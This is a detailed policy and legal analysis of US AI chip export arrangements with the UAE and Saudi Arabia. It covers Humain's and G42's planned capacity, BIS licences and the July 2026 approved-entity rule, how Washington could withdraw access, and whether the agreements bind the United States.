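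The purpose of the chips seems to have changed as well. According to Chavez, Saudi officials had described the first Nvidia deployment as a sovereign asset for training national AI models. In November, Humain said the xAI project would help train and run future versions of Grok, xAI's model. Stargate UAE's partners, by contrast, emphasized inference. An American limit on training large models would probably affect the announced Saudi project more directly than Stargate UAE.

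AWS separately agreed to deploy and manage up to 150,000 Nvidia chips in its AI Zone in Riyadh, which would draw about 290 megawatts in total. It is unclear from Humain's announcement whether these chips count towards the 600,000.

The Saudi government linked the company deals to the diplomatic agreement. In *Elon Musk and Jensen Huang Announce Supercomputing Projects and Advanced Technologies* (2025), the communications ministry (MCIT) wrote that the two executives' announcements came in conjunction with the launch of the AI partnership. That link could shape Saudi expectations, but it doesn't make a company's plan an American promise. The US government never promised to ensure that Humain reached 600,000 chips.

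### How much exists by late 2026

Humain's next Nvidia plan, announced in October 2026, was for up to 84 megawatts of capacity and about 27,000 chips, less than a twentieth of the 600,000 it had discussed a year earlier. According to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026), Humain would start installing Blackwell Ultra chips, the type in the GB300, in the last quarter of 2026 and add Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems in 2027. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) dated the start of large-scale deployment to mid-2027. Humain's announcement gave no contract value, so it is weak evidence of a firm order.

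The plan allows about 3.1 kilowatts per chip, compared with 1.9 for a GB300. Either the Vera Rubin systems use considerably more power or the 84 megawatts include cooling and other equipment. An unnamed American customer would use 50 of the 84 megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Much of the planned computing power would therefore be located in Saudi Arabia but serve an American customer.

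In September 2026, MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* reported that Humain and the developer DataVolt had begun building at another site, Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea. The work covers the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus. The cloud company Nebius may take up to half of those 100 megawatts, but Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus* describes its agreement as a preliminary framework.

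On November 8, 2026, Humain signed two loan agreements with Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund, worth up to $667 million. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), up to $293 million will pay for chips that draw about 25 megawatts, which would be roughly 13,000 GB300s. The other $373 million will pay for substations, power lines and grid connections for up to 1 gigawatt. Humain is preparing for up to forty times as much computing power as the chip loan will buy. If American chips stopped arriving, much of that grid capacity would have no immediate use.

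The loans turn just over half of a non-binding financing framework from January 2026 into signed agreements. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that the framework provided for up to $1.2 billion and 250 megawatts. The oil company Saudi Aramco has also taken 49 percent of Humain, leaving the PIF with 51 percent. That transaction brought in roughly $2.6 billion in contributions for future investments. In September 2026 Humain was preparing for a possible stock-market listing but had not set a date, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026).

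| Announcement | Size | Status in public sources |
|---|---|---|
| First Nvidia phase, May 2025 | 18,000 GB300s, about 35 MW | Later presented as the first cluster with xAI |
| xAI data center, November 2025 | More than 500 MW | Companies plan to develop it jointly |
| AWS AI Zone, expanded November 2025 | Up to 150,000 chips, about 290 MW | Partnership announced |
| Nvidia plan, November 2025 | Up to 600,000 chips, about 1.2 GW | Three-year plan covering two countries |
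| Oxagon campus | 1.5 GW | First 100 MW under construction |
| Nvidia plan, October 2026 | About 27,000 chips, up to 84 MW | Deployment planned from late 2026 |
| National Infrastructure Fund loans, November 2026 | Chips for 25 MW, grid for up to 1 GW | Signed |

It is much harder to tell how many chips are running. Combs (2026), in *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco*, reported an expansion in August and wrote that AWS's cloud project was ready to launch that year. This suggests progress with companies other than Nvidia but does not establish how many AMD systems are in service. Humain's announcements mostly concern future capacity, and several may describe the same buildings or chips.

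Humain's long-term targets have also varied. Around its launch, it planned 1.9 gigawatts by 2030, according to Bridgemena's *HUMAIN and NVIDIA Forge Strategic Partnership to Build AI Factories*. By October 2025, Chavez was citing 6.6 gigawatts of planned capacity. In November 2026, Arab News gave a target of 3 gigawatts by 2030. Humain may have cut its plans by more than half, but 6.6 gigawatts could equally have been a target for a later year.

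Humain has announced far less financing than even 3 gigawatts would require. At Reuters' figure of $30 billion a gigawatt for Stargate UAE, 3 gigawatts would cost about $90 billion. The loans and the contributions from the Aramco transaction come to about $3.3 billion, less than 4 percent of that. Customers such as AWS may pay for their own chips, and Humain can raise more money, but given this gap, it would be unfair to blame only a US slowdown if Humain missed its target.

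### The two bargains compared

Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock in November 2026 that Nvidia's deals with G42 and Humain are based on agreements between governments. But those agreements differ in how much the governments promised.

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Government text | US "will facilitate" cooperation, including the launch of a 1 GW data center | Partnership "encompasses" the supply of advanced chips; no quantity or project |
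| Follow-up | Working group within 30 days | None in the joint statement |
| Security conditions | US standards, customer checks and audits, with few details | Protection from "foreign influence", with no public details |
| Investment in return | $1.4 trillion over ten years, plus matching data centers | Almost $1 trillion, with no date or matching formula |
| Operators | OpenAI and Oracle at Stargate UAE | Humain at its own sites, AWS in the AI Zone |
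| Export status | No licence needed for AI chips going to listed recipients since July 2026 | Licence still needed |

The two countries' security terms are more alike than the table suggests. Chavez expected export licences for both to forbid Chinese technology and personnel and to give the United States inspection rights. In November 2025 the Commerce Department also made both companies' approvals depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which it did not spell out. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) raised publishing these requirements as a policy consideration. Until Washington publishes them, outsiders will struggle to judge whether a company that lost its chips had broken the rules.

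The kind of influence Washington has over each project depends on who operates it. American companies are to run the computing power at Stargate UAE, so a US law could govern how they use it without stopping chip shipments. Saudi Arabia's Humain is to run the data centers it builds with Nvidia, so Washington would have to rely more on export controls and licence conditions there. AWS's AI Zone is closer to the Stargate UAE arrangement.

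As far as the joint statement shows, Saudi Arabia also has no working group to which it could take a complaint. The Saudi communications minister did discuss wider AI cooperation with David Sacks at Davos in January 2026, according to MCIT's *Communications Minister Discusses Expanding Cooperation on AI Policy and Technological Innovation* (2026). But such meetings are easier to stop than a working group that both governments have promised to set up.

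The Emirati bargain contains more commitments that someone could later say were broken. It identifies a project and its size, and Washington has since given listed Emirati recipients an export privilege that it would have to take away. The Saudi bargain mostly leaves Washington free to decide how many chips to send and when, though a complete halt would conflict with a partnership that expressly includes the supply of advanced chips. If Washington merely slowed deliveries, the UAE would have a stronger complaint than Saudi Arabia, because it could compare the chips it received with the gigawatt that the United States had agreed to help launch.

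## How did the promises become permission to ship, and can it be withdrawn?

Exporters such as Nvidia needed permission from BIS to ship chips, which neither the framework with the UAE nor the partnership with Saudi Arabia gave them. In autumn 2025 BIS issued licences for American companies operating in the UAE, and that November it approved sales to G42 and Humain. In July 2026 it stopped requiring licences for chips going to certain recipients in the UAE. BIS can withdraw each of these permissions, usually without warning and without showing that the recipient did anything wrong.

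### Five months of delay

In early October 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that the UAE deal had stalled. According to a summary by the financial news site investingLive (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick insisted that the Emiratis first finalize their investments in the United States, and those investments had not yet materialized. Worries about China also contributed to the delay. A TipRanks summary adds that Lutnick had initially supported the deal. The delay frustrated Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and the White House's David Sacks.

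The Journal's sources were anonymous, but Bloomberg's reporting is consistent with their account. According to Arabian Business, Bloomberg reported that BIS approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia exports after nearly five months, once the UAE had made concrete plans to invest a reciprocal amount in America. The New Arab's *US approves Nvidia AI chip exports to UAE* says a government spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commerce Department was "fully committed" to the partnership.

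Lutnick's demand went beyond the public terms, which set no date for the UAE's matching investment. Emirati officials had little basis for a formal complaint, because the published framework set no date for chips either.

The export regulations allow such a wait despite their time limit on licence decisions. *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires officials to decide every licence application, or refer it to the President, within 90 days. But that period starts only when BIS registers a complete application, and it can pause while BIS negotiates conditions with the applicant, checks the recipient or seeks assurances from a foreign government. An application can therefore stay open far longer than 90 days. Exports to Humain still need licences, so Washington could slow Saudi deliveries in this way without refusing or revoking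 anything.

### American companies first

In September 2025, Microsoft became the first company to obtain export licences for the UAE under the second Trump administration. The licences let it ship the equivalent of 60,400 Nvidia A100s, an older chip that Microsoft used as a unit of measurement. It was shipping GB300s, each of which does the work of several A100s, so it needed far fewer than 60,400 chips. Microsoft had already built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the country under licences from the Biden administration. The new chips would bring the total to 81,900, nearly four times as much.

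Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025) that the company had been on the verge of running out of computing capacity in the UAE. G42 was still waiting for approval in November. Smith, who sits on G42's board and so had reason to sound hopeful, expected the approval to come as people in Washington learned more about the steps G42 had taken, but he would not predict when.

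BIS had good reason to start with Microsoft, which Lutnick had named in May as an acceptable operator. The company had already met the security conditions of earlier licences, and BIS could hold an American firm responsible if chips went missing from its data centers.

It is unclear how many American companies received licences that autumn. News reports in November put the price of 35,000 GB300s at about $1 billion. At that price, the several billion dollars Bloomberg reported would buy 100,000 chips or more, probably far more than Microsoft's licences covered. Other American companies may have received licences too, although Smith was still describing their approvals as yet to come. Bloomberg's figure may also include servers and other equipment.

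### The November 2025 approvals

On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips. At 72 chips to a rack and 140 kilowatts per rack, 35,000 chips fill about 486 racks and draw about 68 megawatts. G42's chips could fill about a third of the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, and equaled 7 percent of the 500,000 chips a year that the UAE could reportedly import under the May 2025 draft. Humain's approval covered nearly twice the 18,000 chips in its first phase with Nvidia, but less than 6 percent of the 600,000 it hoped to deploy.

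The word "equivalent" presumably lets the companies buy other chips with the same total computing power, but the department did not explain how it would calculate equivalence between chip models.

The US Commerce Department may not have settled the details of its security and reporting requirements by the time of the announcement. It said its Bureau of Industry and Security "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" and would monitor compliance on an ongoing basis.

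The announcement coincided with the Saudi crown prince's visit to Washington (Business Recorder, *US authorizes export of advanced American semiconductors to companies in Saudi, UAE*, 2025). The UAE's ambassador attributed the decision to the White House and said it followed sustained engagement between the two governments (Al Otaiba, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, 2025). The timing suggests that political leaders, more than licensing officers, decided when the chips could be exported.

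The Commerce Department named the buyers when it announced the approvals, but the exporter holds the licence. Under BIS's procedures, a licence states a quantity and a dollar value and normally lasts four years, and the exporter must tell the buyer which conditions the buyer has to meet. If BIS issued ordinary licences in November 2025, they would run until about November 2029.

The Middle East Institute described the approvals as a regulatory precedent for American engagement on AI. Humain still depends on such licences. They were G42's main route for less than eight months, until BIS offered the UAE much better terms.

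### The July 2026 rule

A BIS rule that took effect on July 10, 2026, moved the UAE from country groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, the group of close partners. The Federal Register published the rule four days later. BIS gave mainly defence and commercial reasons for the change, but also credited the UAE with effective export controls.

Exporters can ship many sensitive goods to A:5 countries without applying for individual licences if they meet the conditions of a standing permission called License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA). Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, that STA now covers exports of some military equipment, commercial satellites and spacecraft to the UAE.

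Joining Country Group A:5 would normally also have lifted the licence requirement on AI chips for the whole UAE, but BIS kept the requirement and exempted only the recipients on a new approved-entity list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the EAR.

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | Other goods under STA | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
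| G42 and Core42, its cloud-computing company | Yes | No | April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| MGX, the state-linked investment company | No, but BIS intends to review applications favorably | No | Not applicable |
| Other companies | No | No | Not applicable |

A shipment of chips qualifies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. Microsoft, for example, cannot use its exemption to supply chips to an unlisted Emirati company. The exemption for government agencies does not cover state-owned companies or the agencies' contractors.

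The rule sets no limit on the number of chips G42 can buy. Its previous allowance was 35,000, and on paper the rule allows more than the reported quota of 500,000 a year. In practice, Nvidia's supply, G42's money and the space in its data centers now limit how many it can buy.

The rule may also have released G42 from the security and reporting conditions of November 2025. Under BIS's procedures, licence conditions stop binding a foreign buyer once it can receive the same goods without a licence. G42's entry on the approved-entity list contains no conditions to replace them, though G42 may have given Washington separate undertakings that neither side has published. In *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026), Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, defended the change on security grounds. He could be right if G42 keeps its controls in place, but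 BIS could enforce them more directly when they were written into licences.

### How the rule relates to the earlier promises

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) linked the exemption to the May 2025 framework in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), describing license-free chips as "consistent with" the framework and saying that the UAE had reaffirmed its investment commitments, including matching investment. The framework's four published sentences do not mention chips, so the BIS statement is the clearest official sign that the two governments had chips in mind. But BIS did not say that the framework required the exemption, and an American official could withdraw the exemption while maintaining that the framework was intact.

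The matching commitment is firmer now that BIS has repeated it while granting the UAE something in return. Until July 2026, its main official source was a White House fact sheet. The rule's figure for past investment is harder to believe. BIS valued the UAE's foreign direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion, about thirty times the $35 billion that the White House gave for 2023. BIS may have counted pledges or holdings of shares and bonds.

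The rule may also help carry out the promise to make Emirati investment "more efficient". Foreign investors sometimes have to notify the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) before buying into an American company with critical technology, so that it can review the purchase for national-security risks. The law firm Morgan Lewis's *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains that an investor eligible for STA can avoid some of these filings. For now that seems to help only the UAE government, because G42 and Core42 are not eligible for STA.

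MGX received the weakest of the new benefits. BIS said it intends to review MGX's applications favorably, but it said so in the rule's explanatory introduction, not in the regulations, and each shipment still needs a licence. The benefit to MGX was also the most controversial part of the rule. MGX had invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with President Trump's family, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report. Senator Elizabeth Warren condemned the decision and called for Lutnick to testify. A later administration could drop the policy without amending any regulation, and might want to because of MGX's connection to the Trump family's business.

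The remaining controls on the UAE depend on the Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration had promised to repeal. As the law firm Covington explains, BIS requires licences for the most powerful chips going to unlisted firms in the UAE under the worldwide requirement that this rule added to the EAR. If BIS repealed the rule without writing a new requirement for the UAE, unlisted Emirati firms could probably import those chips freely, because the UAE is now in Country Group A:5. BIS did write a separate requirement for less powerful AI chips.

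### What happens on April 6, 2027

The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire automatically on April 6, 2027, "absent subsequent notice by BIS", according to a note in the regulations. BIS added in the rule's introduction that the two firms will have to apply to keep their approved status if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by that date.

The regulations and Covington both give the date as April 6, 2027, but other law firms have reported it differently. Egan, Leiter and colleagues, in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, give April 10, 2027. Morgan Lewis writes of 270 days after April 6, which would be January 1, 2028, but in its own note it counts the 270 days from July 10, 2026, which gives April 6, 2027.

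The note in the regulations doesn't mention becoming an American company. Read literally, it ends the approvals on April 6 unless BIS acts, even if G42 has become an American company by then. The introduction implies that BIS would extend the approvals in that case, and G42 could fairly expect an extension, but the regulations don't require one. If G42 doesn't become an American company, the Commerce Department could still restore its access later by approving it again.

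BIS did not define "U.S. companies", so it is unclear whether G42 would qualify by incorporating in the United States, moving its headquarters there, or selling a majority of its shares to Americans. For the eight American companies on the list, BIS used a different phrase, "U.S.-headquartered", which suggests that the location of a company's headquarters matters but doesn't settle the question.

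G42 has taken the deadline seriously. In July 2026 it was considering selling shares to American investors, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). According to Eastmoney's *阿布扎比G42据悉考虑引入美国控股股东 以确保获得先进AI芯片* (2026), by September G42 was in preliminary talks about bringing in an American company as majority shareholder and was also discussing setting up a new entity in the United States, but had made no final decision.

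The UAE would give up much more under some of these options than others. Creating a new American entity might leave control in Abu Dhabi, but selling a majority stake could end the UAE's control of its leading AI company, which its national security adviser chairs. Because BIS left the term undefined, it can see what G42 offers before deciding whether it is enough. G42 has to plan a corporate restructuring without knowing what would satisfy Washington.

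After April 6, the approvals for American companies and Emirati government agencies would continue. Much of Stargate UAE could therefore still receive chips if OpenAI or Oracle took delivery and used them. But if G42 owns the chips, as Epoch AI believes, G42 might count as the final recipient, in which case each exporter would need a licence. Exporters might still be able to use what remained of the November 2025 licences, since the regulations do not cancel an unused licence when goods become licence-free.

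### Who gives permission

The Departments of Defense, State and Energy can slow or block an ordinary licence. Each may review any application and has 30 days to recommend approval, conditions or denial. If a department doesn't respond in time, BIS treats it as having no objection. When the departments disagree, an interagency Operating Committee reviews the case and its chair decides. A department that still objects can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which decides by majority vote, then to a review board chaired by the Commerce Secretary, and finally to the President.

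Far fewer officials decide who joins the approved-entity list. A company asks BIS for an advisory opinion, and the Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser. BIS considers American security and foreign-policy interests, as well as the company's record and ability to comply. The Defense and Energy Departments have no formal role, and the rule gives no department a way to appeal.

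Other departments can examine each new application for an ordinary licence, but once a company is on the list, it can receive any number of shipments without another review. BIS expected the whole rule, including its provisions on military and industrial goods, to reduce applications by only about 50 a year. But a single application can cover thousands of chips, so 50 fewer could mean much less scrutiny.

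Concentrating the decision in the Commerce Department made it easier to give the UAE access and would also make it easier to take that access away. A Commerce Secretary who wanted to remove G42 would not have to win a vote among departments.

### How each permission can end

BIS can revise, suspend or revoke any export licence, in whole or in part, without notice. It can stop a shipment at any stage, and if the chips are already on their way, it can order the carrier to return them or unload them at any port of call.

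Until 2011, the regulations provided for stopping an export that had already been licensed only when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) knew that someone had broken the rules or was about to. The bureau's *Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations* (2011) deleted that restriction. BIS explained that the United States might acquire an interest in preventing an export after licensing it, "including a foreign policy interest". Humain could therefore meet every condition and still lose its chips because American policy had changed. This would happen in a slowdown, when the reason for stopping shipments would have nothing to do with the buyer's conduct.

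Licence exceptions such as STA are just as easy to withdraw. A federal regulation, *Restrictions on all License Exceptions*, lets BIS suspend or revoke them without notice to protect national security or foreign-policy interests. That provision may not cover G42's chips, because the July 2026 rule lets the company receive them without a licence or a licence exception.

To end that permission early, BIS would amend the regulations to remove G42 from the approved-entity list. The Export Control Reform Act exempts such changes from the usual requirements to publish a proposal, invite public comments and delay the effective date. BIS used the exemption for the July 2026 rule, which took effect on the day it became available for inspection. It could remove one company or close the whole list just as quickly. The rule has a procedure for adding names but none for removing them, so a company has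 no promise of a warning or a hearing.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could also leave G42 on the approved list but add it to the Entity List of restricted foreign parties. Under the July 2026 rule, approval does not override the limits in Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations, which include the Entity List's requirements. BIS also bars the use of licence exceptions for companies on the Entity List unless their entry allows it. But adding G42 would mean treating it as a security threat, which would be hard to justify if BIS only wanted to slow AI development.

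BIS's emergency powers are even less suited to a slowdown. According to the eCFR's *Protective administrative measures*, BIS can temporarily deny a company's export privileges when necessary to prevent an imminent violation, so it has no such grounds against a company that is following the rules.

Congress could require licences again or ban the exports, and its members have proposed several bills on chip exports. A bill would usually need the President's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto. Passing a law would take much longer than a decision by BIS, but a later administration could not reverse the law alone.

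| Permission | Who could end it | What it would take | Must the recipient have broken a rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for Humain, and any still valid for G42 | BIS | Revocation or suspension, without notice | No |
| Future licences for Humain | BIS and reviewing departments | Denial, or delay | No |
| G42's and Core42's approval, before April 6, 2027 | BIS | An amendment, without public comment | No |
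| G42's and Core42's approval, on April 6, 2027 | Nobody needs to act | Expiry | No |
| Approval of the eight American companies and UAE agencies | BIS | An amendment, without public comment | No |
| Favorable review for MGX | BIS | A change of policy | No |
| Any of these | Congress | A new law | No |

Letting G42's approval expire would be the least conspicuous of these steps. US officials could say they had only let a published deadline pass, whereas revoking a licence or removing a name would look like a decision against a partner. In the first few months of 2027, the United States could therefore reduce the UAE's access to chips with unusually little diplomatic damage. It has no such option for Saudi Arabia, although BIS could quietly slow new licences for that country.

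### Chips already delivered

Revoking a permission stops future shipments, including those in transit, but BIS's rules on revocation do not require a buyer to return chips that have already arrived. The United States would have to negotiate for their return or rely on the companies that own them. Each delivery therefore reduces the number of chips Washington could still withhold.

The rule gives G42 a reason to take delivery early, because G42 can import any number of chips until April 6, 2027, but cannot be sure of its access afterwards. If it fills the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE before then, about 100,000 GB300s will be in Abu Dhabi, nearly three times as many as it could have bought under the November 2025 approval. A shortage of chips or finished buildings could keep the number lower.

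The EAR still applies to the chips after delivery, so G42 could not freely pass them to an unlisted Emirati company or send them abroad. Licence conditions can also remain in force, so BIS can keep requiring reports and security measures from Humain.

The export rules also restrict some uses of the chips. Covington explains that suppliers may need a licence to provide chips, and Americans may need one to provide support, if they know that the chips will train AI models for Chinese companies and that the models will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. General Prohibition 10 also bars people from dealing with goods they know are connected to a past or imminent breach of the export rules. Morgan Lewis notes that both restrictions still apply to companies on the approved-entity list.

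None of these rules would stop G42 from training an ordinary Emirati model on chips it had imported lawfully. The EAR mainly controls the movement of goods and certain dangerous uses, and training a large model is not in itself one of them. To extend a slowdown to computing power already in the Gulf, Washington would need a new restriction on how the chips are used or the cooperation of whoever runs them. American operators such as Microsoft and OpenAI would have to obey a US law, but Humain would be harder to compel.

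Washington could also restrict software and spare parts. The chip controls already cover some software for advanced AI chips and servers, and a data center needs replacement parts as its equipment fails. Withholding software and parts would gradually make the chips less reliable but would not switch them off. A buyer with stored spare parts could probably keep many of its chips running long after Washington stopped all new shipments.

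## Are the agreements binding in law?

The agreements are probably not legally binding. The two public texts lack most of what lawyers look for in a binding agreement, and the trade rules and contracts that do bind the United States or its companies would give the Gulf states few grounds to sue. The main doubt is whether any unpublished documents behind the texts contain firmer wording.

### The forms a US promise can take

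Under the Constitution, a president needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present to make a treaty. Presidents make most binding international agreements without that vote, as executive agreements. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the State Department recognizes three sources of authority for them: an earlier treaty, a statute, or the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution. Under international law, an executive agreement is as binding on the United States as a treaty.

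Governments also sign non-binding instruments, which create political expectations but no legal duty. The United States told the UN's International Law Commission in 2025 that it values them for their flexibility.

| Form | Approval needed in Washington | Example | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present | North Atlantic Treaty | Yes |
| Agreement authorized by Congress | A statute | US–UAE civil nuclear agreement, 2009 | Yes |
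| Agreement on the president's authority alone | None | Reconstruction investment fund with Ukraine | Yes |
| Non-binding instrument | None | Memorandum with Iran, June 2026 | No |

An agreement's importance is a poor guide to whether it is legally binding. The United States has a binding agreement with Saudi Arabia on motor vehicle safety standards, while the State Department lists the Iran memorandum as non-binding. The billions of dollars at stake in the chip agreements are therefore not evidence that those agreements are binding.

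### Applying the tests

The State Department's lawyers decide whether a document is binding, using criteria in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023). The parties must intend to be legally bound, the subject must be significant, and the wording must be precise enough for someone to judge whether each side has performed. The regulation's example of a promise that is too vague is one to "help develop a more viable world economic system". Intent matters most, however, and can make even a vague promise binding. Missing signatures or final clauses can suggest that the parties did not mean to be bound. A document's title doesn't determine whether it is binding, so a memorandum of understanding can be.

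The UAE framework easily passes the test of significance, but its wording is only partly specific. It gives a working group 30 days to meet, which can be checked, but there is no way to measure whether Washington has done enough to "facilitate" a data center.

The US–UAE text that the US Department of Commerce published is probably not legally binding. It is a press release with no signatures, start date, duration, exit clause or dispute procedure. Two governments that wanted legal duties around a 5-gigawatt campus would normally have included at least some of these. Emirati lawyers could argue otherwise because it says that the United States "will" facilitate cooperation, and drafters of non-binding documents usually choose softer words. The White House's *United States and United Arab Emirates Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a set of principles written eight months earlier,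 says that the two governments "intend to" collaborate.

Saudi Arabia's partnership has a stronger claim to be binding because of its form. The US secretary of state and the Saudi foreign minister signed it, and both can bind their countries. Its wording, built around the verb "encompasses", is weaker evidence of a binding agreement. The joint statement, reproduced in Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, the US Issue Joint Statement*, describes a "firm commitment" to advance innovation and technological progress, which is so broad that it would be hard to enforce. The Trump administration also signed technology memoranda with Japan and South Korea in 2025, and a former State Department official told the American Institute of Physics that these had much in common with the non-binding documents of earlier administrations. The Saudi memorandum probably follows the same pattern.

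An international court might give less weight to what Washington says it intended. In 1994 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that hears disputes between states, ruled that the signed minutes of a 1990 meeting were a binding agreement between Qatar and Bahrain, even though Bahrain's foreign minister said he had never meant to conclude one. The court looked at the minutes themselves, which listed commitments the two governments had accepted. The UAE framework refers to "joint commitments" without listing them. If the governments also signed a private document listing them, the UAE would have a much stronger argument that the agreement is binding than it can make from the press release.

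### The nuclear comparison

The United States already has a binding technology agreement with the UAE. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act requires an agreement with a country's government before American companies can export reactors or nuclear fuel there. The UAE signed a 30-year agreement in 2009 and committed not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, the two routes to material for a bomb.

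The president must submit each of these agreements to Congress for review, which includes a 60-day period described in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Statutory Legislative Procedures*. Congress can block an agreement by passing a resolution, but the president may veto the resolution. No such procedure exists for AI chips.

Even the nuclear agreement doesn't guarantee supply. It permits trade and sets its conditions, but an American company still needs a licence to export a reactor or fuel. A chip agreement in the same form would therefore not have guaranteed the UAE any particular number of GB300s, but its fixed term, agreed safeguards and congressional backing would have made it harder for Washington to withdraw quietly.

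In the White House's *Joint Statement by President Biden and President Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan* (2024), the two presidents nonetheless called the nuclear agreement the "gold standard" for securing the next generation of technologies. The UAE Embassy now uses the same phrase for the AI partnership, which has none of the nuclear agreement's legal mechanisms.

Washington worked on a binding nuclear agreement and a memorandum on AI with Saudi Arabia at the same time. The White House announced a framework for nuclear cooperation in November 2025, during the visit that produced the AI memorandum. The two energy ministers signed the resulting agreement on July 20 and 22, 2026, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, and it then went to Congress for review. American law required a binding agreement for nuclear exports. The two governments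 evidently knew how to draft a binding technology agreement, but they settled for a memorandum on chips.

### What Washington has to report

The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the secretary of state to send Congress the executive agreements that presidents make without the Senate's consent. In 2022, Congress extended the act to "qualifying non-binding instruments". An instrument qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy, or if the chair or ranking member of either congressional foreign affairs committee asks about it in writing. The State Department must send Congress the texts every month, with the legal authority for each, and publish many of them at least every 120 days. Instruments made under military or intelligence authorities are exempt.

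Both AI texts appear significant enough to qualify. But under the Code of Federal Regulations, the State Department will usually not submit documents that record the general outcomes of senior officials' meetings if the documents become public within 30 days. The Emirati press release and the Saudi joint statement arguably fit that description, but an unpublished memorandum or list of commitments would not.

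The State Department (2026) reported twelve non-binding instruments to Congress on January 30, 2026, and none was with Saudi Arabia or the UAE. One was a joint fact sheet from ministerial talks with Australia, so the department does sometimes report published outcomes of meetings. The list is weak evidence about the AI texts because nearly everything on it dates from December 2025. Texts concluded in May and November would more likely appear in the reports for June and December 2025. The Congressional Research Service mentions neither AI text in its September 2026 review of the published lists, but it discusses only a selection.

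The reporting system also works poorly. According to the Cato Institute (2026), government auditors found that nearly a third of the 311 agreements and instruments reported between October 2023 and March 2025 were late. One reached Congress almost five months after it became final. But failing to report a document doesn't change whether it is binding.

Congress has a better way to find out what the governments agreed, because any of four committee leaders could use the act to request the Gulf documents. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee used it to request the text of an arrangement with El Salvador on detaining people removed from the United States, and the State Department submitted the text the next month. A request might still not reveal spoken promises, since the act requires officials to write down binding oral agreements but apparently not non-binding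 ones. If negotiators discussed the figure of 500,000 chips a year only orally, there may be no document recording it.

### Would a promise outlast the president?

The State Department bases non-binding instruments on the president's authority to represent the country in foreign affairs. The next president has the same authority and can use it to take a different position. This happened with the UAE. The 2024 principles included a plan for a memorandum of understanding on AI, overseen by a "High-Level Mechanism". Joe Biden left office four months later, and the Trump administration announced its own framework with its own working group. Emirati officials had no reason to object because the new offer was better, but they would have had no legal grounds to object to a worse one.

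A binding agreement would commit the United States no matter who was president, though a new president could still withdraw if the agreement allowed it. The Justice Department's *Congressionally Mandated Waiting Period for Submitting a Notice of Withdrawal*, an opinion on the Open Skies Treaty, holds that only the president can exercise a treaty's right of termination, and that Congress cannot even impose a waiting period. Although this is the executive branch's view of its own powers, a president who wanted to withdraw would act on it.

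If an agreement has no exit clause, Washington might try to leave it by arguing that circumstances had fundamentally changed. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out this doctrine. The United States never ratified the convention but generally accepts the article as customary law. The change must be one the parties did not foresee, affect circumstances that were an essential basis of their consent, and radically transform the obligations they have yet to perform.

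The ICJ applies these conditions strictly. In 1997 it rejected Hungary's attempt to abandon a dam project it had agreed to build with Czechoslovakia. Hungary relied partly on advances in environmental knowledge, but the court ruled that these were not completely unforeseen. A US government that cited new knowledge of AI's dangers would face the same problem, because the 2024 principles already acknowledged the technology's "challenges and risks". Greater danger also wouldn't change what the US had agreed to do, since the chips would be no harder to ship than before.

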